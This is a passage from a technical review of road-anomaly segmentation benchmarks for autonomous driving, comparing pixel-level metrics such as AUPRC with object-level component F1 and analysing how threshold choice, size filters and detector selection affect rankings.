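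However, the size scores probably leave out most false alarms. PixOOD's component F1 on the still images is 1.9 percent over all sizes, far below its score in any single size class. The overall F1 could hardly be that low if the four classes together included all the same false components. The breakdown is therefore better evidence about missed anomalies than about hallucinated ones. PixOOD covers tiny anomalies better than RbA does, but its mean PPV is 7.6 percent, against 25.7 percent for RbA, so much more of what it marks is ordinary scenery.

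## How much do object-level scores depend on the threshold and clean-up?

Component metrics score a single mask, so the results depend on the threshold and clean-up used to turn the score map into that mask. One simple clean-up step can change a detector's component F1 by more than 30 points without changing its AUPRC or FPR95.

### The benchmark's default mask

If researchers submit a score map without a mask, SegmentMeIfYouCan builds the mask in two steps. It first sets the pixel threshold to δ*, the value that gives the best pixel F1 over the whole test set. It then deletes every predicted component smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 or 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21.

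In the ten-pixel example, pixel F1 peaks at 75 percent with δ just below 0.70. The mask then contains three of the four anomalous pixels and one normal pixel. With ten times as many normal pixels, δ* rises to just below 0.90, and the mask contains only two anomalous pixels. So δ* depends on both the detector and prevalence, and it tends to rise as anomalies become rarer. Most images from an ordinary drive contain no anomaly, so by the same criterion the benchmark's threshold is probably too low for everyday driving.

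Both steps use information that a vehicle would not have. Computing δ* requires the test labels, which the benchmark's code can access but competitors can't. Chan and colleagues based the two size limits on the smallest true components and acknowledge that this uses knowledge of the ground truth. On both test sets, the limit is larger than the smallest true component.

Chan and colleagues defend the default by pointing out that it is optional, and they encourage competitors to submit their own masks. They also tested whether δ* is a reasonable choice for component F1.

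### How close the default threshold comes to the best one

The mask with the best pixel F1 can have a poor component F1. Take the earlier test set with a mattress of 9,600 pixels and four bricks of 100 pixels each, and suppose a detector's score map gives these two masks:

| | Higher δ | Lower δ |
|---|---|---|
| What the mask covers | the mattress only | the mattress, all four bricks and 1,000 pixels of road around the mattress |
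| Pixel F1 | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Obstacles found | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean component F1 | 33.3% | 100% |

The default would give the higher δ, because 1,000 pixels of loose outline lower pixel F1 more than four missed bricks do. Because δ* depends on pixel F1, the bias of pixel-level metrics towards large obstacles can also affect a component score.

The loss was much smaller on real detectors. Chan and colleagues varied δ for six detectors on each test set and compared the mean component F1 at δ* with the best value at any δ. The two were equal for some detectors, including SynBoost on RoadObstacle21. The largest gap on RoadAnomaly21 was 2.8 points, for maximized entropy, which could have scored about 37.3 percent instead of 34.5. The largest gap on RoadObstacle21 was 4.1 points, for maximum softmax, which is a lot for a detector that scores only 6.9 percent. Its best δ was 0.30 away from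 δ*, compared with at most 0.05 for all the others.

These results support δ* as a fair way to compare detectors. They are weaker evidence of performance on a road, because both thresholds were chosen using the test labels. A developer has to choose δ on other images, and could lose more than 4 points by doing so. The benchmark's public validation images are of little use for this, with only 16 true components for RoadAnomaly21 and 45 for RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them because they include so few road surfaces and obstacle types.

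### What the size filter removes

The size filter affects the scores far more than the threshold does. Chan and colleagues scored the same detectors with and without the filter. In the table, each cell gives the result with the filter, then without it, and the missed and false counts are for τ = 0.5.

| Detector | Test set | Missed obstacles | False components | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
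| Maximized entropy | RoadObstacle21 | 177 → 177 | 158 → 758 | 54.2% → 30.3% |
| SynBoost | RoadObstacle21 | 185 → 185 | 363 → 1,432 | 40.4% → 19.2% |
| Road inpainting | RoadObstacle21 | 131 → 127 | 586 → 4,789 | 40.2% → 9.3% |
| Maximized entropy | LostAndFound test-NoKnown | 781 → 778 | 598 → 2,813 | 55.0% → 32.7% |
| SynBoost | LostAndFound test-NoKnown | 930 → 931 | 230 → 535 | 53.0% → 47.7% |
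| Road inpainting | LostAndFound test-NoKnown | 749 → 743 | 646 → 4,852 | 56.9% → 25.2% |

On these two test sets, the filter removes thousands of tiny false components but almost no detected obstacles. It helps road inpainting most, cutting its false components on RoadObstacle21 from nearly 15 per image to 1.8. Road inpainting nearly ties with SynBoost on that test set only because of the filter.

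On LostAndFound test-NoKnown, the filter reverses the order of the three detectors. With the filter, road inpainting ranks first, followed by maximized entropy and then SynBoost. Without it, SynBoost is ahead of maximized entropy by 15 points and road inpainting by 22, because SynBoost's unfiltered masks contain few small specks.

Neither order is definitive. Any real system would probably discard isolated specks, so scoring raw masks penalises a detector for errors that a simple filter would remove. But the filter also sets a minimum size for the obstacles a detector can report, and a suitable minimum depends on the camera and on how far ahead the car has to see. A minimum of 20 or 100 pixels would give different scores, and perhaps a different order.

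Too high a limit can make a method miss more objects, as it did on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, where Chan and colleagues applied the anomaly-track settings to mostly small objects. At τ = 0.5, SynBoost misses 97 of the 165 true components without the filter and 107 with it. The filter also lowers its mean sIoU from 35.3 to 27.9 percent. But mean component F1 rises from 13.3 to 38.0 percent, because the filter reduces the false components from 723 to 62. Whether to use the filter here therefore depends on whether missed obstacles or F1 matters more.

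The ensemble on RoadAnomaly21 is the most extreme case. Without the filter, its mask contains 1,528,861 false components at τ = 0.5, or about 15,000 per image, and its mean component F1 falls from 3.4 percent to 0.0 percent. The mean PPV of these components is 12.6 percent, slightly below the share of evaluated pixels that are anomalous, 14.4 percent. The components therefore land on anomalies about as often as randomly placed ones would.

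For the other nine detectors on RoadAnomaly21, the scores are surprisingly almost identical with and without the filter. Maximum softmax, for example, has 714 false components with the filter and 713 without it, whereas on RoadObstacle21 it has 1,503 with the filter and 9,624 without it. Deleting components can't increase the number of false ones, so the two RoadAnomaly21 figures can't come from exactly the same mask. The scores may be so close because the filter stayed on for most detectors in the "unfiltered" run. The table is therefore only weak evidence that small specks don't matter on that test set.

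### Masks built from boxes and segments

Component F1 therefore measures a detector together with its post-processing. If deleting small specks can add 20 or 30 points, a better way of building masks might add more. Several recent methods refine an existing detector's score map using whole objects.

*OoDDINO* adds an object detector to RPL or RbA without changing that model's weights. The detector, based on Grounding DINO, draws boxes around likely anomalies. A small network then predicts two pixel thresholds for each image, one for inside the boxes and one for outside. A lower threshold inside the boxes lets the mask include low-scoring parts of an object without also marking low-scoring background elsewhere.

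Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, refine RbA's score maps with SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. They combine these scores with SAM's image features so that the output follows object outlines. They also multiply the scores by a map of the road to suppress anomalies elsewhere. They fine-tuned SAM's mask decoder to turn these inputs into an anomaly map, which they merge with RbA's original scores.

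The table compares both methods with their base detectors. It also includes VL-Anomaly, a text-guided detector by He and colleagues that has no separate step for building masks from boxes or SAM segments.

| Base detector | Addition | Test set | AUPRC | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | Boxes and two thresholds | RoadAnomaly21 | 83.4% → 87.3% | 30.1% → 56.1% |
| RPL | Boxes and two thresholds | RoadObstacle21 | 85.9% → 94.1% | 56.6% → 86.5% |
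| RbA | Boxes and two thresholds | RoadAnomaly21 | 90.9% → 85.6% | 46.8% → 54.9% |
| RbA | Boxes and two thresholds | RoadObstacle21 | 91.8% → 94.5% | 60.9% → 89.9% |
| RbA | SAM segments | RoadAnomaly21 | 91.54% → 96.39% | 46.8% → 61.5% |
| RbA | SAM segments | RoadObstacle21 | 98.24% → 98.26% | 60.1% → 69.6% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Text descriptions | RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7% → 95.1% | 48.6% → 48.7% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Text descriptions | RoadObstacle21 | 93.3% → 91.0% | 69.8% → 70.1% |

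Boxes and segments raise component F1 by 8 to 30 points, usually much more than they raise AUPRC. On RoadAnomaly21, however, text descriptions raise AUPRC by 6.4 points and component F1 by only 0.1.

With RbA on RoadAnomaly21, *OoDDINO* raises component F1 by 8.1 points but lowers AUPRC by 5.3. Mean sIoU also falls, from 55.7 to 46.2 percent, so the new masks cover the average anomaly less well. The F1 gain probably comes from fewer false components, and the method may miss more anomalies than RbA alone. The metrics don't conflict in this way on RoadObstacle21, where mean sIoU rises from 58.4 to 73.0 percent and mean PPV from 58.8 to 80.4 percent.

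The SAM-based method's gains of 0.02 points in AUPRC and 9.6 points in F1 probably come from different images. Zheng and colleagues list maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21 with an AUPRC of 94.4 percent and an FPR95 of 0.4 percent, exactly its results on the 30 public validation images, but their component scores for older detectors match the full test set. RbA's AUPRC on the validation images was also already so high that it could hardly improve.

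It is also unclear how much of the F1 gain comes from building better masks. Both methods add a large pretrained model and further training, which can improve the scores themselves. The papers' tests of individual parts give AUPRC and FPR95 but not component F1. They do show that the simplest ways of adding objects don't work well:

- When *OoDDINO* treats every pixel outside a Grounding DINO box as normal, RPL's AUPRC on obstacle images falls from 96.9 to 77.1 percent, and its FPR95 rises from 0.09 to 15.3 percent. An obstacle without a box is lost completely. Adding the two learned thresholds brings AUPRC back to 97.1 percent.
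- When Zheng and colleagues give RbA's score map to SAM as a prompt without fine-tuning, AUPRC on RoadAnomaly hardly changes, from 85.4 to 85.9 percent. With fine-tuning it reaches 92.3 percent.

Box detection works less well for small obstacles. The improved object detector in *OoDDINO* has an average precision of 0.465 for small objects in the obstacle track, compared with 0.850 for medium and 0.870 for large ones. An obstacle without a box can still be detected using the second threshold, but only if its scores stand out from the background. Adding segments also takes time. With the largest version of SAM, Zheng and colleagues measured 0.37 seconds per image, twice as long as RbA alone.

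### Thresholds chosen without test labels

A method that builds its own masks can also avoid δ*. *OoDDINO* gets its thresholds from a network trained on synthetic images. The segment-level detector by Shoeb and colleagues flags a segment if its features are more likely under a model of obstacles than under a model of free road. Clipomaly, by Reichard and colleagues, needs no threshold because its segmentation network assigns each pixel a label directly, and anomaly is one of the possible labels.

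A detector that produces its own mask with a fixed rule is at a disadvantage against detectors that use the default mask, because the benchmark sets the default mask's threshold using the test labels. If it still has the better component F1, the result is more convincing. However, a finished mask does not let the operator adjust the threshold δ. With a score map, they can lower δ on a motorway, where a miss may be worse than a false alarm.

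For detectors that do output a score map, the maximal detection margin (MDM) measures how precisely someone would need to set δ. Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) proposed it in *Maskomaly* because a deployed system has to use one threshold, which is also the reason Humblot-Renaux and colleagues gave for AUTC, the area under the threshold curve. Ackermann and Sakaridis show an image on which maximized entropy has an AUPRC of 95.5 percent but also gives high scores to large non-anomalous areas.

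To compute MDM, we choose a quality measure, such as pixel F1, and a minimum value for it. MDM is the length of the longest unbroken range of thresholds over which the measure stays above the minimum:

MDM = max (*y* − *x*), over all ranges from *x* to *y* in which every δ exceeds the minimum

Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so MDM does too, and higher is better. If pixel F1 is above 60 percent for every δ from 0.2 to 0.7 and for no other δ, MDM is 0.5, or 50 percent. The table gives results on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly. The second Maskomaly row shows a version tuned on the test images.

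| Detector | AUPRC | MDM for pixel F1 above 60% | MDM for pixel F1 above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 38.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ObsNet | 54.7% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximized entropy | 79.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Maskomaly | 70.9% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Maskomaly, tuned | 80.8% | 62.6% | 20.8% |

Maximized entropy has an AUPRC 8.8 points higher than standard Maskomaly, but Maskomaly has a much wider range of usable thresholds. Its range for a pixel F1 above 60 percent covers more than half the scale and so must include the midpoint. A developer who set δ to 0.5 without using any labels would therefore have achieved that score with Maskomaly. Maximized entropy's range is too short to guarantee this. The tuned version of Maskomaly gains almost ten points of AUPRC, but its range for a pixel F1 above 70 percent shrinks by more than 40 percent.

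Maskomaly's wide range comes partly from its use of Mask2Former, which assigns most pixels to a region with a value close to 0 or 1. Few pixels therefore enter or leave the mask as δ moves through the middle of the scale.

Like AUTC, MDM changes if we rescale the scores. Suppose a detector works well for thresholds from 0.04 to 0.25, which gives an MDM of 21 percent. Taking the square root of every score doesn't change the ranking of the pixels or the masks that thresholding can produce, but the range now runs from 0.2 to 0.5 and MDM rises to 30 percent.

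Measuring MDM also requires labels, and a wide range on one test set doesn't guarantee that the same thresholds work on another. The results above use pixel F1, so a detector could have a wide margin and still miss small obstacles at every threshold within it. MDM's definition allows other quality measures, and mean component F1 would be a natural choice. It would show how far δ can drift before the detector starts to miss obstacles or report false ones, which a single component score at δ* cannot show.

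## How much do method rankings change between the two families?

AUPRC and mean component F1 rank detectors in nearly the same order when the detectors differ widely in quality, but the two orders can be almost opposite when the detectors have similar AUPRC.

Spearman rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same detectors agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. It uses only each detector's rank, so a gap of 0.03 points between neighbours counts as much as a gap of 30.

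If *n* is the number of detectors and *d* is the difference between a detector's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Tied detectors each get the average of their ranks. Papers on road anomalies rarely publish this number, but readers can calculate it from the papers' results tables.

### The detectors of 2021

The table lists the ten detectors that Chan and colleagues tested on RoadAnomaly21. Three of them have not come up yet. Mahalanobis scores a pixel by the distance between its features and those of the known classes, MC dropout measures how much predictions vary across repeated randomised runs, and the void classifier learns an explicit anomaly class.

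| Detector | AUPRC | Rank | Mean component F1 | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.5% | 1 | 34.5% | 1 | 0 |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 2 | 11.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 3 | 12.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Embedding density | 37.5% | 4 | 9.2% | 4 | 0 |
| Void classifier | 36.8% | 5 | 7.6% | 5 | 0 |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 6 | 6.0% | 6 | 0 |
| MC dropout | 28.9% | 7 | 4.9% | 8 | 1 |
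| Maximum softmax | 28.0% | 8 | 5.9% | 7 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 9 | 2.9% | 10 | 1 |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 10 | 3.4% | 9 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 6, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 6 / (10 × 99) = 0.96

The two orders differ only in three swaps between neighbours. The other test sets in the same study give similar values for AUPRC, but FPR95 agrees less well with component F1. (A positive value means that detectors with a low FPR95 tend to have a high F1.)

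| Test set | Detectors | AUPRC and F1 | FPR95 and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 11 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| LostAndFound test-NoKnown | 11 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation | 10 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Road inpainting accounts for more than half of the disagreement between the FPR95 and F1 rankings on RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound test-NoKnown. On RoadObstacle21 it ranks third by F1 but ninth by FPR95, and on LostAndFound test-NoKnown it ranks first by F1 but eighth by FPR95.

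Based on these figures, someone choosing a detector in 2021 would probably have made almost the same choice using either AUPRC or component F1. The AUPRC ranking agrees less with rankings by fewest missed obstacles and by fewest false components, the two errors that matter on the road. The next table gives these correlations at an overlap threshold τ of 0.25.

| Test set | AUPRC and F1 | AUPRC and fewest missed | AUPRC and fewest false |
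|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

On RoadAnomaly21, maximum softmax has the second-fewest false components but ranks eighth on AUPRC. On RoadObstacle21, embedding density ranks last on AUPRC, although only three detectors miss fewer obstacles. Despite its high correlation with F1, AUPRC may therefore not rank detectors correctly by misses or by false alarms. In F1, strength on one kind of error can offset weakness on the other, as in the near tie between SynBoost and road inpainting.

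### Six detectors within three points of AUPRC

Three years later the picture looked very different. Shoeb and colleagues compared their segment-level detector, LR, with five leading detectors on RoadObstacle21. Their method has four steps:

1. A regular grid of points prompts SAM to outline segments across the image. Filters discard duplicates, poor outlines and segments outside the region of interest.
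2. SAM's mask decoder supplies a vector of 2,048 numbers describing each segment.
3. The method compares this vector with 10,000 stored vectors from free road and 10,000 from obstacles, all taken from recordings by a test vehicle. For each set it averages the similarity to the five nearest vectors.
4. If the segment is at least as similar to the obstacles as to the road, the method marks the whole segment as an obstacle.

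The rule ignores how rare obstacles are. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates the likelihood of an obstacle, but prefer it for safety. They also tried comparing the segments with Gaussian mixture models and normalizing flows, which both estimate a probability density for each set. UEM, in the table below, is a pixel-based detector.

| Detector | AUPRC | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean component F1 |
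|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1% | 54.3% | 59.1% | 57.4% |
| UEM | 94.4% | 49.8% | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.2% | 55.7% | 75.4% | 68.2% |
| UNO | 93.2% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| EAM | 92.9% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| LR, nearest neighbours | 92.0% | 62.9% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| LR, Gaussian mixtures | 91.9% | 59.5% | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| LR, normalizing flows | 77.1% | 46.5% | 77.5% | 62.7% |

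For the first six rows, the rank correlation between AUPRC and component F1 is −0.94. RbA ranks first on AUPRC and last on F1, and the reverse is true of LR with nearest neighbours. Without LR, the correlation across the other five detectors is still −0.90.

The rankings differ mainly because the AUPRC values are close together. They span 3.1 points, while the F1 values span 21. Among the RoadAnomaly21 detectors of 2021, AUPRC spanned 68 points. Before rounding, Mask2Anomaly leads UNO on AUPRC by 0.03 points, yet its F1 is 9.5 points lower. Detectors at this level already rank most of the obstacle area well, so AUPRC changes little with the number of small obstacles they miss or small patches they falsely detect.

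The 2021 results show the same effect on a smaller scale. The three weakest detectors on RoadObstacle21 (MC dropout, the ensemble and embedding density) have AUPRC values within three points of each other, and their order is reversed on F1.

Differences this small can also change between publications. *OoDDINO* lists RbA with an AUPRC of 91.8 percent and a component F1 of 60.9 percent on RoadObstacle21, probably for another version of the detector. If these scores replaced the ones above, RbA would rank last on both metrics, and the correlation for the six detectors would rise from −0.94 to −0.09.

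### How the choice of detectors shapes the correlation

The rank correlation of −0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Six detectors can be ordered in 720 ways, and only 6 of those disagree with a given ranking at least this strongly. But this calculation assumes that the choice of detectors doesn't favour disagreement, and including only leading detectors does.

A detector that a rival beats on both metrics seldom counts as state of the art, so the detectors that remain mostly trade one metric for the other. If no detector in a table beats another on both metrics, the two rankings are reversed and their rank correlation is −1, whatever the metrics measure. In the table from Shoeb and colleagues, EAM is the only one of the first six detectors that another, UNO, beats on both AUPRC and F1.

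Adding weaker detectors can turn the correlation from negative to positive. Including the two other versions of LR moves it from −0.94 to −0.38. Combining the original six detectors with the eleven that Chan and colleagues tested on the same images gives 0.90, because each of the six beats all eleven on both metrics. AUPRC therefore separates weak detectors from strong ones well but helps little in choosing among these six.

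Shoeb and colleagues also compared six detectors on LostAndFound test-NoKnown. NFlowJS is a detector trained on synthetic examples of unfamiliar objects.

| Detector | AUPRC | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | 89.3% | 54.6% | 59.7% | 61.8% |
| PixOOD | 85.1% | 30.2% | 78.5% | 44.4% |
| LR, nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 49.7% | 95.9% | 72.6% |
| Road inpainting | 82.9% | 49.2% | 60.7% | 52.3% |
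| SynBoost | 81.7% | 36.8% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| DaCUP | 81.4% | 38.3% | 67.3% | 51.1% |

The correlation here is 0.26, but it rises to 0.80 without PixOOD, which ranks second on AUPRC and last on F1. Because removing one detector changes the correlation this much, it is weak evidence about the metrics in general.

LR has the best F1 by more than ten points because almost everything it marks is a real obstacle, yet NFlowJS covers the average obstacle better. Shoeb and colleagues describe LR's false-negative rate as relatively high and attribute its lower AUPRC to the obstacles that SAM fails to outline. Here, it is the pixel-level ranking that penalises LR for missing obstacles, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about pixel-level metrics.

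PixOOD, by contrast, has the second-highest mean PPV in the table but the lowest mean sIoU, so its mask leaves much of the average obstacle uncovered. Its AUPRC shows that a good part of the obstacle area gets higher anomaly scores than nearly all of the road. As with RbA on SOS, the low F1 could come from either missed small obstacles or a poor pixel threshold δ.

### The anomaly track in January 2024

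The two families' rankings differed less on RoadAnomaly21. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) introduced ContMAV, a network with two output branches. One learns a typical feature vector for each known class and scores a pixel by its distance from all of them. The other learns to give unfamiliar pixels feature vectors close to zero. ContMAV averages the two scores. The paper compared it with four entries from the public leaderboard, including two versions of RbA.

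| Detector | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, with outlier data | 94.5% | 4.6% | 64.9% | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| Maskomaly | 93.4% | 6.9% | 55.4% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| ContMAV | 90.2% | 3.8% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| RbA, without outlier data | 86.1% | 15.9% | 56.3% | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| DenseHybrid | 78.0% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 24.1% | 31.1% |

The rank correlation between AUPRC and F1 is 0.70, and it would be 1 without ContMAV. With only five detectors, about one in nine random orderings would agree at least this well, so the value is weak evidence either way. Unusually, FPR95 agrees with F1 better than AUPRC does, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

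On the full leaderboard of 31 January 2024, ContMAV ranked first on FPR95, mean PPV and mean component F1, fourth on AUPRC and sixth on mean sIoU. As with LR, it led on F1 because it marked fewer false components. It covered anomalies less well than RbA with outlier data, which had a mean sIoU more than ten points higher.

### The ISSU results

The best evidence that the two families agree comes from the ISSU dataset of Indian road scenes. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* plots AUPRC against component F1 for its detectors and fits a straight line through the points. The fit has an R² of 0.837 on one test set and 0.857 on the other, equivalent to Pearson (rather than rank) correlations of about 0.91 and 0.93. The paper suggests that the two metrics agree because ISSU's anomalies vary so much in size.

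The evaluation protocol is not labeled on the plots, but the axis ranges are consistent with detectors trained on ISSU's own images and scored over the whole scene. The AUPRC axes end near 60 and 80 percent, and the F1 axes end near 20 and 30 percent. Scores computed only on the road would not fit on these axes, because some of their AUPRC values exceed 90 percent.

A good straight-line fit can hide reversals among the best detectors. Under the protocol that the plots seem to use, the still images give these results for three region-based detectors and PixOOD:

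| Detector | AUPRC | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.1% | 20.2% |
| EAM | 76.8% | 20.7% |
| UNO | 71.4% | 27.7% |
| PixOOD | 20.3% | 1.9% |

The three region-based detectors rank in opposite orders on the two metrics, but the line still fits well because PixOOD scores far below them on both. A similar split appears when the detectors train on Cityscapes instead. On the still images, scored over the whole scene, pixel-based detectors have an AUPRC under 12 percent and region-based ones over 37 percent. R² is 0.69 for all eleven detectors but 0.33 for the eight region-based ones.

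The published tables for these Cityscapes-trained detectors have enough data to compute a rank correlation under four conditions. The second row excludes one detector because its component scores there are all listed as 0.0, which looks like a missing result.

| Scored area | Images | Detectors | Correlation of AUPRC and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | Still images | 11 | 0.71 |
| Whole scene | Video frames | 10 | 0.93 |
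| Road and anomalies only | Still images | 11 | −0.23 |
| Road and anomalies only | Video frames | 11 | 0.80 |

The first and third rows are hard to reconcile with the explanation based on size. Both use the same images, anomalies and detectors, so the anomaly sizes are identical, but the correlation falls from 0.71 to −0.23 when the rest of the scene becomes void.

False alarms off the road explain the agreement better. When the whole scene is scored, pixel-based detectors trained on Cityscapes mark so much unfamiliar Indian scenery as anomalous that they do badly on both metrics. The resulting gap between them and the region-based detectors produces most of the agreement. When the scenery is excluded from scoring, PixOOD's AUPRC on the still images rises from 11.4 to 92.3 percent, the highest of any method, while UNO's rises only from 55.5 to 66.3 percent.

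UNO still ranks well ahead of PixOOD on component F1 for those images. The table compares the two detectors only on the road and the anomalies.

| Detector | Images | AUPRC | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | Still images | 92.3% | 58.9% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| UNO | Still images | 66.3% | 29.0% | 67.9% | 38.5% |
| PixOOD | Video frames | 84.3% | 50.5% | 35.8% | 33.6% |
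| UNO | Video frames | 49.1% | 31.9% | 34.6% | 26.2% |

On the still images, PixOOD's mask covers the average obstacle twice as well as UNO's, and its AUPRC is 26 points higher. UNO has the better F1 because a much larger share of what it marks is real obstacle. On the video frames, UNO loses that advantage, and PixOOD leads on both AUPRC and F1.

The same division appears across all eleven detectors on the still images. AUPRC has a rank correlation of 0.82 with mean sIoU and −0.75 with mean PPV, so detectors with a high AUPRC tend to cover obstacles well but produce masks with many false patches. On these images, AUPRC would be the better guide for a developer worried about missed obstacles, while component F1 would be more useful for one worried about false alarms.

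Adding outlier data to RbA's training has a similar effect. On the still images, with only the road and anomalies scored, its AUPRC rises from 62.4 to 76.1 percent while its F1 falls from 25.6 to 17.5 percent. Mean sIoU improves slightly, but mean PPV drops from 38.6 to 24.6 percent. Whether a developer would keep the change therefore depends on which of AUPRC and F1 they compare. Outlier data doesn't always lower F1. When RbA is trained on ISSU's own images, adding it raises F1 from 29.5 to 37.0 percent.

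Changing which pixels are void can even reverse a ranking within one family. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, tested fast versions of PixOOD with two pretrained feature extractors on LostAndFound:

| Feature extractor | AUPRC, road region only | AUPRC, full frame |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 0.20% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 0.31% |

DINOv2 leads by more than eight points when scoring covers only the road region, but DINOv3 is slightly ahead on the full frame. The full-frame values are so close to chance that their order means little, but they show how much a road-only score leaves out when a camera sees the whole scene.

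### Rankings and reporting in 2026

The scores from 2021 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, and the comparison is harder to repeat with newer papers. The 2026 paper on VL-Anomaly (He et al.) is an exception because it reports both families of metrics for ten detectors on each SegmentMeIfYouCan test set. The rank correlation between AUPRC and component F1 is 0.90 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.95 on RoadObstacle21.

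The two families can still rank the leading detectors differently despite these high values, which come from ten mostly older detectors whose AUPRC on RoadObstacle21 ranges from 3.4 to 93.3 percent. The top two on that dataset, VL-Anomaly and Mask2Anomaly, switch order between AUPRC and F1, although their F1 scores are almost equal.

*LARAD* (2026), a detector that reasons about the layout of the scene, has the newest high AUPRC on RoadAnomaly21, 96.59 percent on the private test labels, but no published component result there. That AUPRC is the highest in its comparison and about two points above RbA's leaderboard entry from January 2024. Its FPR95 of 2.51 percent is second to UNO's 1.98 percent. Among the component results already mentioned, ContMAV's 63.6 percent is still the highest on RoadAnomaly21. The highest on RoadObstacle21 is the 89.9 percent that *OoDDINO* reached in 2025 by refining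 RbA, more than eleven points above LR.

With AUPRC this high, the six detectors on RoadObstacle21 suggest that another point or two reveals little about component F1. Several other papers from 2026 nevertheless leave component metrics out:

- Delić and colleagues report AUPRC and FPR95 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, where their detector SAFe sets a new best result for obstacles. They do evaluate objects on *OoDIS*, using instance AP, but those scores are not comparable with earlier component F1 values.
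- Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, report AUROC, AUPRC and FPR95.
- De Martino and colleagues report AUPRC and FPR95, which they describe as the primary metrics of the standard benchmarks.
- Zhang and colleagues report AUPRC, AUROC and FPR95 for lidar points. They also compute AUPRC separately for each of 19 driving sequences, so that a long sequence cannot dominate the comparison. A large object can still dominate within a sequence.

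The omission matters most for methods that work on whole patches. Yan and Elger look for gaps in the predicted road and crop each connected gap as a patch. They then use CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check whether the patch shows a known class. Patches that do get a score of 0.05, and the rest get 0.99. Each decision therefore keeps or removes an entire candidate obstacle.

On the RoadObstacle21 validation images, the method raises AUPRC from 88.5 percent for Maskomaly, the detector it builds on, to 93.2 percent. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, adding prompts for unexpected objects raises AUPRC further, from 67.4 to 75.0 percent, with FPR95 unchanged at 11.2 percent. The gain could come from one large patch or from dozens of small ones. Counts of missed and false components would show which, and the labels needed to compute them are public.

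Pixel-level rankings also influence which detectors researchers develop further. De Martino and colleagues chose to speed up PixOOD partly because it ranked first on LostAndFound. Their version runs at up to 75 frames per second on an embedded processor, fast enough for use in a vehicle. But in the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, the original PixOOD has the lowest component F1 of the six detectors on LostAndFound. Selecting by component F1 would have favoured LR, although the objects it misses and the computation needed to run SAM might have ruled it out.

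## Where do object-level scores mislead, and what do alternatives change?

Component F1 can count a useful detection as two errors, and it can fail to penalize a detector for overlooking an animal in a herd. Both problems arise because it relies on overlap ratios and treats touching pixels as one object. Several alternatives solve one of these problems, but most have their own weaknesses.

### Loose masks

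Suppose a prediction of 500 pixels completely covers an obstacle of 100 pixels. The obstacle's sIoU and the prediction's PPV are both 100/500, or 0.20, which is below the lowest τ. The benchmark therefore counts one missed obstacle and one false component at every τ, although a car braking for this prediction would be braking for a real object.

Deleting the prediction would improve the score. If the detector finds four other obstacles perfectly, its F1 is 8/(8 + 1 + 1), or 80 percent, with the loose mask and 8/(8 + 1), or 89 percent, without it.

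Component F1 counts each obstacle once, but small obstacles need a more exact outline to count as found. A mask that covers a whole obstacle fails at every τ once its area is four times the obstacle's, which for a square obstacle means a margin of half its width on each side. With a 6-pixel margin, an obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels has an sIoU of 0.21 and is missed at every τ, while one of 100 by 100 pixels has an sIoU of 0.80 and is found at every τ.

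The metric is right to penalize a mask five times too large if the car has to steer around the obstacle, because the mask may block a free lane. Mean sIoU also gives the detection partial credit. But the error counts are the same for an oversized mask as for a miss in one place and a false detection in another. On RoadObstacle21, maximized entropy has 151 false components at τ = 0.25, the lowest τ that Chan and colleagues tabulate, and the counts don't show how many of them touch an obstacle.

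### High PPV with few detections

A detector that marks very little can still have a high mean PPV. On LostAndFound test-NoKnown, maximum softmax has a mean PPV of 62.2 percent but misses 1,256 of the 1,709 obstacles, even at τ = 0.25. ODIN has a lower mean PPV of 48.0 percent but finds 996 obstacles, more than twice the 453 that maximum softmax finds.

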